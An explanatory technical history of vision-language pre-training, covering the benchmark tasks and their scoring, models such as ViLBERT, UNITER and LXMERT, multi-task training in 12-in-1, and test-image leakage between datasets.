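# From task-specific to general-purpose vision-language pre-training

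## The tasks, and three ways one model can cover them

Vision-language pre-training means training a neural network on images paired with text, typically photographs and their captions, before using it for any particular task. The tasks that follow, such as answering a question about a picture, are called downstream tasks. Around 2019, researchers prepared a pre-trained model for a handful of benchmarks, one at a time. By 2026, people give a single general model a picture and type what they want done with it. Whether the later model covers more than the earlier one depends on the tasks, how researchers score them, and what "covering" a task means.

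### The tasks and their scores

Six tasks recur throughout this history. They are easiest to tell apart on a single picture, such as one in *Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation* (Cho, Lei and colleagues, 2021) that shows a man in a blue shirt jumping over a yellow fire hydrant.

| Task | What goes in | What should come out | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering (VQA) | The photograph and "What color is the man's shirt?" | "Blue" | Agreement with ten human answers |
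| Image captioning | The photograph | "A man is jumping over a fire hydrant" | CIDEr |
| Image-text retrieval | That caption and a pool of photographs, or the reverse | The matching photograph, or the matching caption | Recall at K |
| Visual grounding | The photograph and "yellow fire hydrant" | A box around the hydrant | Share of boxes whose overlap with the true box exceeds 0.5 |
| Reasoning over image pairs (the NLVR2 dataset) | Two photographs and a statement, such as "Both images show a hydrant" | True or false | Accuracy |
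| Text-to-image generation | The caption | A new picture | FID, among others |

The scoring rule for question answering comes from *VQA* (2015), the paper that introduced the dataset. Ten people answer each question, and a model's answer earns min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. Three matches are enough for full marks, so if four people answer "yes" and six "no", either answer gets full marks. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field, shows that a program that always answered "yes" would score 71% on the yes/no questions under this rule, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them. VQA v2, the 2017 revision that most later papers report, keeps the rule but reduces the bias in the answers by pairing questions with similar images that call for different answers.

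Most early models also turned the task into multiple choice, picking from the 3,000 or so most frequent answers in the training data. Cho and colleagues found that 1,558 of the 26,280 questions in their test set (about 6%) had a best answer outside this list. UNITER, a strong multiple-choice model, scored 74.4 on the questions inside the list and 10.0 on the rest. Their own model, which writes its answer as text, scored 71.4 and 13.1. Both models did poorly on the questions outside the list, but there are so few of these that they barely affect the overall average.

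CIDEr compares a model's caption with several human captions of the same image. It counts the runs of one to four words they share and gives more weight to runs that are rare across the dataset. Scores can exceed 100, and the models Cho and colleagues compare on COCO, the standard captioning dataset, score between 109 and 124. A correct caption can score badly if it uses unusual words.

Recall at K is the share of queries for which the right item appears among the model's top K results, with K usually set to 1, 5 and 10. It depends heavily on how many items the model searches. *Vision-Language Pre-training*, a 2022 Microsoft survey by Gan, Li and colleagues, puts the usual pool at 1,000 to 5,000 images, while a real image search runs over hundreds of thousands.

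Overlap in grounding is measured by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left scores 0.5, and so just fails. Many models from 2019 to 2021 chose a box from candidates proposed by a separate object detector, so they could not answer correctly if the detector missed the object.

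NLVR2 is scored by accuracy, and guessing gets about half the statements right. The task is awkward for pre-trained models because their training pairs each text with one image, while NLVR2 pairs each statement with two. In figures compiled by Cho and colleagues, UNITER reaches 73.9% when it processes both images together with the statement. It reaches 77.9% when it processes the statement with each image separately and then passes information between the two results, which takes roughly twice as much computation.

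Text-to-image generation has no single right answer, so its scores are statistical. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Language Intelligence*, list three: the Inception score, FID and R-precision. FID uses an image classifier to extract features from a batch of generated pictures and from real ones, then measures how far apart the statistics of the two sets are, so lower is better. A model could score well on FID while ignoring the caption. R-precision tests whether a picture matches its text by checking whether a retrieval model, given the picture, finds the caption it was generated from.

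A more recent survey, *Vision Generalist Model* (2025), lists the same tasks, though it treats pair reasoning more broadly, and adds instruction-based image editing. It also includes pure vision tasks such as object detection and segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object). The outputs of these tasks include words, rankings, boxes and pictures, and each type seems to need a different last layer in the network. This is the practical obstacle to one model covering all the tasks.

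### Pre-training, fine-tuning and use without training

Nearly all these models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Survey of Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how an image becomes a similar sequence, with one vector per detected object, grid cell or square patch. The transformer then recomputes every vector, layer after layer, from a weighted mix of the others in the sequence, so the vector for the word "hydrant" can draw on the part of the image that shows one.

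In pre-training, the network learns to optimise a pre-training objective, which needs no labels beyond the captions. A common objective is to predict words hidden from the caption. Given the photograph and "A ___ is ___ over a fire hydrant", the network has to predict "man" and "jumping". Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one downstream task. Researchers usually first add a task head, a small output layer that turns the network's vectors into, say, a score for each of 3,000 possible answers.

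Researchers often keep part of a network frozen, that is, unchanged while the rest trains. Most models before 2021 froze the object detector that supplied their image vectors, because training it together with the transformer was technically difficult. In *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced the detector with the image encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. With the CLIP encoder unfrozen, vision-language pre-training raised the VQA score by 9.26 points, from 64.66 to 73.92. With a frozen detector, it raised the score by 5.72 points, from 66.70 to 72.42. The two encoders had also learned from quite different data, so freezing may account for only part of the gap.

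Zero-shot use involves no training on the task. The user supplies the input and at most a description of the task. In few-shot use, the prompt also includes a few worked examples. Vision papers sometimes use "few-shot" in an older sense, to mean fitting a small classifier to a few labelled images per class. CLIP's paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), uses it this way when it reports that zero-shot CLIP matched a classifier fitted to CLIP's features for four labelled images per class. It also reports poor zero-shot results on more complex tasks, including counting, which people do well without special training.

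### A copy per task, a head per task, or the task in words

The claim that one model handles many tasks can describe three quite different arrangements.

The oldest approach is to pre-train one network, copy it for each task, and fine-tune each copy on its own dataset. *12-in-1* (Lu, Goswami et al., 2019) calls the result "a menagerie of independent task-specific models". For the twelve datasets in that paper, the models had about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in total, and the copy that answered questions could not locate a phrase in an image.

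Their alternative uses one set of weights for all the tasks and adds six heads, since similar datasets can share a head. This brought the total down to 270 million parameters. The average score across the twelve datasets rose from 67.03 to 69.08, with gains on eleven of them. The exception was image retrieval on COCO, which fell from 64.80 to 63.70. Because the datasets have images in common, joint training could expose the model to test images. For example, every test image of RefCOCO, a grounding dataset, also appears in the training or validation data of VQA v2. The team removed such images from training, which reduced the data by about 11%. A model like this can still do only what its heads allow, so a task with a new kind of answer needs a new head and more training.

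The remaining arrangement uses one set of weights for every task and specifies the task in words. Gupta, Kamath and colleagues (2021) built an early example, GPV-1, in *Towards General Purpose Vision Systems*. It takes an image and a request such as "What make is the blue car?", "Locate all the sedans" or "Describe the image", and every task shares the same output layers for text, boxes and relevance scores. By contrast, a conventional system with heads for two standard datasets, one with 1,000 object classes and one with 80, computes scores for all 1,080 classes whatever the request. After training on question answering, captioning, classification and localisation, GPV-1 could find the object described by a phrase without having seen any examples of that task, and with examples it learned faster than special-purpose models. This is real transfer, but to a similar task, since the model had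 already learned to follow requests like "Find all instances of dogs".

Cho and colleagues compared all three arrangements using one model, VL-T5, on seven tasks. Seven fine-tuned copies beat a single set of weights on every task, usually by a small margin: 67.9 against 67.2 on VQA, 73.6 against 71.6 on NLVR2, and 71.3 against 69.4 on grounding. The gap was largest on captioning, with CIDEr scores of 116.1 and 110.8. Separate heads barely improved on one shared text output. The reported scores differ by at most 0.3, while the heads added 172 million parameters to a model of 220 million.

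Sharing weights helped in *12-in-1* but hurt slightly in VL-T5. The two studies used different networks and different task mixes, and the twelve datasets in *12-in-1* did not include captioning, so we can't tell from these results which effect is typical. VL-T5 also takes instructions only in a limited sense, because they are fixed labels, such as "vqa:" or "caption:", that it learned in training to read at the start of the input. The experiment is good evidence that one text output can serve many tasks, but it provides no evidence that the model would follow a request it had not seen before.

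Success in one arrangement does not reliably predict success in the others, and CLIP is the clearest example. Shen and colleagues put its image encoder into a larger network, pre-trained the whole network on image-text pairs and fine-tuned it for VQA. It reached 76.70%, the best published result at the time. They also tested CLIP zero-shot on VQA by having it choose the question-and-answer text that best matched the image, and every version performed near chance. CLIP's weights were an excellent starting point for training, but CLIP could not answer the questions on its own.

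Gan and colleagues want more than a good starting point. They want a single model that performs well across all the tasks with fixed weights or light fine-tuning. They judge it partly by how many training examples, how much computing time, and how many updated parameters it needs to adapt. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each task can meet that standard only if each round takes few resources.

### Periods and names

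Gan and colleagues divide the field's history into three periods. From November 2014 to August 2019, researchers designed small models for particular tasks. From August 2019 to August 2021, they pre-trained models of 110 to 340 million parameters on up to 4 million images and about 10 million image-text pairs. Large-scale pre-training on noisy web data followed, and by the time of the 2022 survey it had reached more than 12 billion pairs and 5 billion parameters. The exact months are chosen for convenience. Gan and colleagues illustrate the transitions with VQA scores, while Li, Zhang and colleagues, writing the same year, start their last era with CLIP in 2021. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same Microsoft researchers, sorts models by what they do instead of by size, from task-specific through pre-trained and unified models to general-purpose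 assistants.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They apply it to any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks, and CLIP is one of their examples. They rejected "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" because neither conveys that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting, and "task-agnostic model" because it describes how the model is trained but not what the training means for applications. A network that needs a fine-tuned copy for every task still meets their definition, so you can't tell from the label which of the three arrangements a model uses.

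The term "task-agnostic" has been applied to different kinds of model. GPV-1's subtitle uses it for a model that takes its task in words, but *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, August 2019) had already used it in its subtitle for a network fine-tuned separately for each task. The ambition to serve many tasks from one pre-trained model is therefore as old as medium-scale pre-training. Since then, the data have grown from millions of captioned images to billions, the pre-training objectives have changed, and users now specify a task with a sentence instead of a new output layer and a labelled dataset.

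## 2015 to 2021: from one architecture per task to pre-training on captions

Before 2019, researchers who wanted a better score on one of these tasks usually designed a new network for it. All of these networks had to work out which words go with which parts of an image, but they produced different kinds of output, so a network for one task could not do another. In 2019 several groups began to train a single transformer on millions of captioned images and then fine-tune a copy for each task. Within months the copies scored higher than the purpose-built networks on most benchmarks.

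### Three purpose-built networks

For retrieval, a 2015 model by Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li ranked a correct caption first for 22.2% of the test photographs in Flickr30K, a dataset of 31,000 photographs with five captions each. Three years later, *Stacked Cross Attention for Image-Text Matching* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported 67.9% with a network called SCAN. SCAN compares the vector of each image region with the vector of every word in the caption, then averages the word vectors, giving the most weight to those most similar to the region. It then compares the region with this average, and the two match poorly if the caption never mentions the region. The mean of these similarities over all regions is the score for the pair. Training pushes the score of a true pair above that of the highest-scoring mismatch in the batch by a fixed margin. Some of the progress since 2015 came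 from stronger image networks.

For grounding, *MAttNet* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) builds on how people describe objects. Someone might call a ball "the red ball" if the others are black, "red ball on the right" if a few others are red, and "red ball next to the cat" if there are a hundred red ones. MAttNet therefore has separate modules for an object's appearance, its location and its relation to nearby objects. It learns which words matter to each module and how much weight to give each module for a given phrase, then picks the candidate box with the highest weighted score. According to the survey *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020), MAttNet became one of the main baselines for grounding, and other models used it as their backbone.

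*Deep Modular Co-Attention Networks for Visual Question Answering* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MCAN, a network whose attention layers come from the transformer. In each layer, words attend to other words, image regions attend to other regions, and regions attend to the words of the question. After six layers, MCAN condenses the words and the regions into one vector and scores 3,129 possible answers. Letting regions attend to one another helped most with counting, where it added 4.5 points. MCAN scored 70.63% on VQA v2, against 69.52% for the best earlier network without a special counting module.

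### The image features they shared

SCAN and MCAN use the same object detector. Anderson, He and colleagues trained it for *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), using 98,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people marked objects and their attributes in detail. Earlier models divided the image into a uniform grid, so an object could fall across several cells. The detector, a standard design called Faster R-CNN, finds boxes around objects and other salient regions and turns each into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The rest of each model uses these vectors and ignores the detector's labels.

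Replacing the grid with these regions raised the CIDEr score of Anderson and colleagues' captioning model from 105.4 to 113.5. They also won the 2017 VQA Challenge with the same features. Other groups then adopted the features, though MAttNet used region features from its own Faster R-CNN. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) counts twelve VQA models that attend to grid cells and nine, including MCAN, that attend to objects.

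By 2019, much of the field processed images in a common way, and text models had a common starting point in BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia. There was no such starting point for connecting images with text, so each network learned the connection from scratch on one task's data. Lu and colleagues built ViLBERT to fill this gap. They pointed out that an excellent visual representation of dog breeds is of little use to a model that can't connect it with the word "beagle".

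### ViLBERT, step by step

ViLBERT is a fusion encoder, a network that processes an image and a text together so that each can affect how the other is represented. Its input is an image and a caption. The shared detector keeps between 10 and 36 high-scoring regions per image and supplies a vector for each. ViLBERT adds to each region's vector the position of its box and the fraction of the image it covers. One extra vector represents the whole image.

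The network has one stream for words and one for image regions. The word stream starts from BERT's weights and passes the words through several layers before they interact with the image, because the region vectors already come from a very deep network and need less processing. The streams then exchange information through co-attention. This works like attention in an ordinary transformer, except that each vector's query is compared with the keys of the vectors in the other stream, and the output is a weighted average of their values.

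Pre-training has two objectives:

- The training software hides about 15% of the words and about 15% of the regions, and the network fills them in from what remains. For a word, it predicts the word itself. For a region, it predicts the probabilities that the detector assigned to each object class. Lu and colleagues did not ask for the exact region vector, because a caption rarely carries enough detail to reconstruct it.
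- The software replaces some images or captions with random ones, and the network predicts whether the two belong together.

The data came from Conceptual Captions, about 3.3 million web images with the descriptions that web pages attach to them. Some links no longer worked, which left 3.1 million pairs. The text is noisy. For example, one caption reads "actors attend the premiere at festival".

Lu and colleagues then copied the network for each downstream task, added a small head and fine-tuned everything. The VQA head scores 3,129 possible answers, the grounding head scores each candidate box, and the retrieval head scores how well a caption and an image match. The fourth task, visual commonsense reasoning (VCR), has 290,000 multiple-choice questions about film scenes. A model must choose the right answer out of four and then the right reason out of four, and it gets credit only if both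 are correct.

| Task | Best task-specific model in the comparison | ViLBERT, no caption pre-training | ViLBERT, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 70.22 (DFAF) | 68.93 | 70.55 |
| VCR, answer and reason | 43.1 (R2C) | 49.48 | 54.04 |
| Grounding (RefCOCO+) | 65.33 (MAttNet) | 68.61 | 72.34 |
| Image retrieval (Flickr30K, recall at 1) | 48.60 (SCAN) | 45.50 | 58.20 |

Lu and colleagues summarise this as a gain of 2 to 10 percentage points over task-specific models. The gains in the table are large on three of the tasks but only 0.3 points on VQA. MCAN, which is not in the comparison, scored slightly higher than ViLBERT on the same VQA test questions (70.63). Caption pre-training accounts for only part of the lead. On VCR, ViLBERT beat the task-specific model by 6 points even before pre-training on Conceptual Captions, because of its design and its use of BERT. In retrieval, ViLBERT did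 worse than SCAN without caption pre-training, which added almost 13 points.

Without fine-tuning, ViLBERT ranked the right Flickr30K image first for 31.9% of captions, so it had learned a usable link between words and images from web data alone. But when Lu and colleagues varied the number of co-attention layers, no single depth was best for every task. VQA did best with six layers and VCR with two, while retrieval was still improving at eight. The differences were small (0.4 points on VCR, for example), so using one depth for all four tasks lost little accuracy.

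ViLBERT could not write captions because it fills in missing words using the words on both sides, and Lu and colleagues did not know how to generate fluent text with such a network.

### Writing and answering from one network

Zhou, Palangi and colleagues (2019) solved this in *Unified Vision-Language Pre-Training for Image Captioning and VQA* by changing which words the network can see. They used one transformer for everything and trained it on Conceptual Captions with two versions of the hidden-word objective. In the bidirectional version, the network predicts a hidden word from all the image regions and the words on both sides. In the left-to-right version, it sees all the regions but only the words before the gap, as it does when writing a caption one word at a time. The two versions share all their weights, and training alternates between them from batch to batch.

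| Pre-training on captions | COCO captioning (CIDEr) | VQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114.3 | 70.0 |
| Left-to-right only | 117.7 | 70.2 |
| Bidirectional only | 116.5 | 71.3 |
| Both | 116.9 | 70.7 |

Each objective helped most on the task it resembles, and the joint model landed slightly behind the better one on each. Zhou and colleagues concluded that using two pre-trained models gives the best scores, and that the joint model is a good trade-off for anyone who can't use two. The gap is small enough that it may be partly due to chance. On the validation images, the joint model was ahead of the left-to-right one at captioning, with 118.0 against 116.7. Pre-training helped far more on Flickr30K, a much smaller captioning dataset, where the joint model raised CIDEr from 56.8 to 67.4.

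### LXMERT: practising on the questions

Tan and Bansal (2019) pre-trained *LXMERT* on different data, 9.18 million image-text pairs with only 180,000 distinct images, all from COCO or Visual Genome. About a third of the texts were questions from VQA v2, Visual Genome, and GQA, a question-answering dataset that puts more weight on reasoning. Much like ViLBERT, LXMERT is trained to fill in hidden words and regions and to predict whether image and text match. In the second half of pre-training it also answers the questions, choosing from a list of 9,500 answers that covers roughly 90% of the questions in the three datasets. Tan and Bansal kept test questions out of the pre-training data but included the training and development questions of the benchmarks on which they later reported scores.

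Including question answering in pre-training raised accuracy on the development sets from 68.9 to 69.9 on VQA, from 58.2 to 60.0 on GQA, and from 72.4 to 74.9 on NLVR2. When Tan and Bansal instead added the same questions to the fine-tuning data for each task, which is the more common approach, scores fell (on VQA, from 68.9 to 68.0).

Zhou and colleagues objected that this makes the model less general, since it relies on expensive human answers taken from the same datasets the model is later tested on. LXMERT's NLVR2 result is the best evidence against this objection, because none of NLVR2's images or statements were in the pre-training data and that score rose the most. But judging a statement about two photographs is fairly close to answering a question about one, and LXMERT was never tested on grounding, retrieval or captioning.

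### What each part of UNITER's training added

*UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) puts words and image regions into one sequence from the first layer, so it needs only one stream. Its base version has 86 million parameters, against 183 million for LXMERT and 221 million for ViLBERT. Lu and colleagues had found that two streams worked better than one. To compare UNITER fairly with ViLBERT, Chen and colleagues trained it on Conceptual Captions alone. It beat ViLBERT by 0.7 points on VQA and by 0.15 to 1.04 points on the three sets of grounding images, so using a single stream at least did not hurt performance.

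UNITER has four pre-training objectives. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize each objective's average loss over all the image-text pairs.

**Hidden words.** The software hides 15% of the words, and the loss is

loss = −log P(hidden words | visible words, all image regions)

P is the probability the network gives to the correct words. If it gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives it 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

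**Image-text matching.** Half the work here is in making false pairs, which the software does by swapping in a random image or text. With y = 1 for a true pair and y = 0 for a false one, and s for the network's score between 0 and 1, the loss is

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

Only one of the two terms applies to each pair. For a true pair the loss is −log s, which pushes s towards 1, and for a false pair it is −log(1 − s), which pushes s towards 0.

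To hide an image region, the software replaces its vector with zeros. The network then either reconstructs the vector, with squared distance as the loss, or predicts the probability the detector assigned to each object class. The final recipe uses both tasks.

**Word-region alignment.** This objective explicitly matches the words of a caption to the regions of its image, which the first three do not. The software uses optimal transport to find the matching with the smallest total distance, where the distance between a word and a region is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. That total is the loss, so the network learns to place a word's vector close to those of the regions it describes.

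UNITER hides either words or image regions in a given example, never both, while ViLBERT and LXMERT hide both at once. If a photograph shows a man on a sofa with his dog and cat, and both the region with the dog and the word "dog" are hidden, the network can only guess. Hiding both at once lowered UNITER's summed score, described below, from 400.0 to 396.5.

Chen and colleagues pre-trained the base network in many different ways and fine-tuned each version on the same tasks. The table shows some of the results. The retrieval columns show the average of recall at 1, 5 and 10 on Flickr30K, and the last column is the sum of the other five.

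| Objectives | Pre-training data | VQA | Image retrieval | Text retrieval | NLVR2 | Grounding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67.0 | 61.7 | 65.6 | 51.0 | 68.7 | 314.3 |
| Hidden words | Text only (BERT) | 69.4 | 73.9 | 83.3 | 50.9 | 68.8 | 346.2 |
| Matching | COCO + Visual Genome | 70.0 | 78.9 | 89.9 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 385.3 |
| Hidden words | COCO + Visual Genome | 71.3 | 77.9 | 89.3 | 74.8 | 72.9 | 386.1 |
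| Hidden words and matching | COCO + Visual Genome | 71.6 | 81.6 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 393.0 |
| All four | COCO + Visual Genome | 72.5 | 83.7 | 93.0 | 76.9 | 74.8 | 400.9 |
| All four | Web captions | 71.6 | 84.3 | 92.6 | 75.7 | 72.8 | 396.9 |
| All four | Both | 72.7 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 77.2 | 75.3 | 405.2 |

(The sum in the first row is the printed one. The five scores actually add up to 314.1.)

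The effect is clearest on NLVR2, where fine-tuning data alone could not teach networks to link words and images. The network with no pre-training got 51.0%, little better than guessing, and pre-training on text alone left it at 50.9%. Pre-training with all four objectives on image-text pairs raised accuracy to 76.9%. In Tan and Bansal's experiments with LXMERT, several versions without image-text pre-training scored exactly 50.9%, probably because the network had learned to give the same answer every time.

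NLVR2 is an extreme case. On VQA, pre-training added 5.4 points in total, of which 2.4 came from text-only pre-training. In retrieval, more than half the gain came from BERT.

In UNITER, most of the benefit of image-text pre-training came from the simplest objectives. Predicting hidden words alone, or matching images with captions alone, raised the sum of scores by about 40 points over BERT, and adding all the other objectives raised it by about 15 more. Reconstructing region vectors had almost no effect by itself (52.2% on NLVR2) but helped a little in combination. LXMERT, by contrast, fell back to 50.9% on NLVR2 when Tan and Bansal removed its hidden-region objectives, even though it still learned to fill in words and match captions. The two networks differ in design, and UNITER starts from BERT's weights while LXMERT starts from random ones, so the value of an objective seems to depend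 on the network it trains.

The full pre-training method also worked at a larger scale. A 303-million-parameter version of UNITER, pre-trained for 3,645 GPU-hours, scored 74.0 on VQA's standard test, compared with 70.9 for MCAN. In image retrieval on Flickr30K, it ranked the right image first for 75.6% of captions, compared with 48.6% for SCAN.

### Similar data against more data

The last three rows of the table compare sources of pre-training data. COCO and Visual Genome together contain 5.6 million captions on about 207,000 images. Chen and colleagues call these in-domain data because they resemble the data used in the downstream tasks. Conceptual Captions and SBU Captions together contain about 4 million web images with one caption each. Pre-training on the in-domain data gave a summed score of 400.9, compared with 396.9 for the web images and 405.2 for both together.

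Chen and colleagues concluded that the model benefits from seeing images similar to those it will meet later. This is plausible, and the results partly support it. Pre-training on the in-domain data, COCO and Visual Genome, scored 0.9 points higher on VQA and 2.0 points higher on the grounding set, both of which use COCO images. Pre-training on web data scored 0.6 points higher in image retrieval on Flickr30K. But the captions also differed. People wrote the COCO captions to describe the picture and the Visual Genome captions to describe individual regions, while web captions are often only loosely related to the image. There were also more in-domain captions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of image similarity from the effects of caption quality and quantity.

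A second experiment gives cleaner evidence. VCR's film stills look little like COCO's images, and its questions are about people's motives and what will happen next. Chen and colleagues used VCR to test two kinds of pre-training, separately and together. The first was the general recipe on captioned images, and the second was pre-training on VCR's own images and text before the usual fine-tuning on the task.

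| VCR, answer and reason (%) | No pre-training on VCR's data | Pre-training on VCR's data |
|---|---|---|
| No general pre-training | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| General pre-training | 54.9 | 57.8 |

General pre-training on millions of captions added 1.4 points, and pre-training on VCR's own 290,000 questions added 2.1. Together they added 4.2, so neither made the other unnecessary. Chen and colleagues dropped the image-text matching objective when pre-training on VCR, because a question about a film scene does not describe the scene.

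### Pre-training aimed at known benchmarks

The results explain why researchers designed pre-training around the tests they planned to use. If images similar to those in the tests help, it makes sense to pre-train on COCO and Visual Genome, the source of most of the tests. If similar objectives help, it makes sense to include matching, which is nearly the same task as retrieval, or question answering, as LXMERT does. Chen and colleagues give another reason to include matching. It trains the single output vector that summarises image and text, which most downstream heads take as input.

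Later models refined the same approach. *Oscar* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) added the names of detected objects to the input as words, so that the model could link the word "dog" in a caption to its image region through the matching label. After pre-training on 6.5 million pairs, it set new records on six tasks. *VinVL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced the 2017 detector with a larger one trained on 2.49 million images from four datasets. Scores rose on all seven tasks tested, including from 73.2 to 76.0 on VQA.

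Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of pre-training partly to objectives that correlate with the downstream metrics, and they tested this idea on a small network. Trained to spot false answers to questions, the network scored 70.1 on VQA and 75.0 on retrieving the right COCO caption. Training it to spot false captions as well raised the caption retrieval score to 78.3 and left VQA about the same, at 69.8.

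As with *12-in-1*, images shared between datasets could put test photographs into the training data. Chen and colleagues removed every downstream validation and test image from UNITER's pre-training data, and matched web addresses to catch Flickr30K photographs that also appeared in COCO. But UNITER's image features came from a detector whose training images included test images from the RefCOCO grounding datasets. All the competing models used detectors with this problem, so Chen and colleagues used the features anyway to keep their scores comparable. They also reran MAttNet with these features, which raised its accuracy by 1.5 points. Some of the reported progress in grounding therefore came from a detector trained on test photographs.

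Seven of the nine datasets on which Chen and colleagues tested UNITER consist of photographs from COCO or Flickr30K. On the other two, which have less familiar images, general pre-training helped by very different amounts, adding 1.4 points on VCR and about 26 on NLVR2. In 2020 Singh and colleagues began to test directly how much pre-training helps on unfamiliar images, by varying how closely the pre-training data resembled the task.

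## 2020: first tests of how far pre-training carried over

At the end of 2019, it was still unclear whether one pre-trained network could learn many tasks at once, or how much pre-training helped when a task looked nothing like the pre-training data. In *12-in-1* (December 2019), Lu and colleagues addressed the first question by training a single network on twelve datasets. A few months later, in *Are we pretraining it right?*, Singh, Goswami and Parikh (2020) addressed the second by varying how closely the pre-training data matched the task.

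### Twelve datasets in one network

The shared part of the *12-in-1* network, its trunk, is ViLBERT, pre-trained on Conceptual Captions. Six task heads sit on top of it.

| Group | Datasets | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | VQA v2, Visual Genome QA, GQA | Two (VQA v2 and Visual Genome QA share one) |
| Image retrieval | COCO, Flickr30K | One |
| Grounding | RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg, Visual7W, GuessWhat | One |
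| Checking a statement against images | NLVR2, SNLI-VE | Two |

ViLBERT produces one vector that summarises the image and one that summarises the text. The question-answering head multiplies the two, number by number, and turns the result into a score for each possible answer. The retrieval head turns the same product into a single score for how well the caption matches the image. The grounding head scores the vector of each candidate region. NLVR2 has two images per statement, so its head joins the products for both before classifying the statement as true or false. SNLI-VE has one image per statement, and its head decides whether the image confirms the statement, contradicts it, or does neither.

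Tasks that share a head can still need different processing, so Lu and colleagues add a task token to the text input, a learned vector that identifies the dataset. The average score was 69.08 with twelve tokens (one per dataset), 68.52 with four tokens shared among similar datasets, and 68.53 with none. The tokens helped only when they separated datasets with the same kind of answer, such as RefCOCO, which uses short phrases, and Visual7W, which uses pointing questions.

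The datasets also differ greatly in size and difficulty. One pass through the Visual Genome questions takes as long as 19.8 passes through RefCOCOg. Trained alone, the network finishes learning RefCOCOg after 5,000 updates and VQA v2 after 84,000. If every dataset contributes a batch at every step, the network overfits the small ones. If training on a dataset stops once the network has learned it, the other tasks keep changing the shared weights and the network forgets what it learned from that dataset.

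Under the stop-and-go rule, the training software checks a dataset's validation score after each pass through it. If the score has improved by less than 0.1% over two passes, the dataset contributes a batch only every fourth step. If the score then drops 0.5% below its best value, the dataset returns to every step. Training without the rule lowered the average score from 69.08 to 68.52, and removing the tokens as well lowered it to 67.92. Twelve separate copies averaged 67.03, so nearly half of the gain over them came from training on all the datasets together.

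### Test photographs in the training data

The overlap between the datasets that Lu and colleagues combined went well beyond RefCOCO. Every COCO retrieval test image also appears in the training or validation data of VQA v2, and 98% of the Flickr30K test images appear in that of SNLI-VE. Although the labels differ between tasks, training on one task can still help with another task's test images. For example, a network that has learned to locate the "blue striped ball" in a photograph has an unfair advantage on a test question about the color of the striped ball in the same photograph.

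The team removed the test images of all twelve datasets from every training and validation set but left the test sets unchanged, so the scores remain comparable with earlier work. This lowered the average score of the copies trained separately on each task from 67.25 to 67.03, with the largest drop on RefCOCO+ (71.11 to 69.47). Those copies had never trained on another task's images, so their scores fell because they had less training data, not because they lost an unfair advantage.

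Leakage is harder to control in data from the web. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION, a set of about 400 million captioned web images, for copies of benchmark photographs. They found identical or near-identical copies of 4.59% of COCO's test images and 1.81% of Flickr30K's. They then used Flickr30K to test OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION. The model ranked the right caption first for 45.6% of the images with an identical copy in LAION, compared with 36.0% of the images without one. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because widely circulated photographs may also be easier to match to captions. The effect on a whole benchmark can be small. Leaving out the leaked images lowered OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, from 54.18% to 53.54%.

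In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) measured a larger effect in data now used to train vision-language models (language models that also accept images). In three earlier open collections, 2.15% to 3.05% of the images also appear in common benchmarks, and a small model retrained without those images scored 2.7 to 3.7 points lower. In their own collection, the overlap is 1.02% and the drop is 1.6 points. These collections, like the benchmarks, mostly contain questions and answers, which may be why so few shared images affect scores so much.

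### What joint training gained and lost

The scores below come from models trained on the cleaned data. The last column gives scores for copies of the all-task model, each fine-tuned for one dataset.

| | Separate copies | One model per group | One model for all | All, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 71.24 | 72.03 | 72.57 | 72.92 |
| COCO retrieval | 64.80 | 65.06 | 63.70 | 65.46 |
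| Flickr30K retrieval | 61.46 | 66.00 | 63.52 | 65.14 |
| RefCOCO+ | 69.47 | 72.79 | 73.25 | 73.45 |
| NLVR2 | 74.25 | 74.62 | 78.44 | 78.87 |
| SNLI-VE | 76.53 | 76.52 | 76.78 | 76.73 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.03 | 68.72 | 69.08 | 69.55 |
| Parameters | 3 billion | 1 billion | 270 million | 3 billion |

Outside COCO retrieval, the single model's gains over the separate copies ranged from 0.25 points (SNLI-VE) to 4.19 points (NLVR2). Most of the average gain came from combining similar datasets, since the four group models already averaged 68.72. NLVR2 was the clear exception, gaining 0.37 points from training with SNLI-VE and almost four more when the other groups were added.

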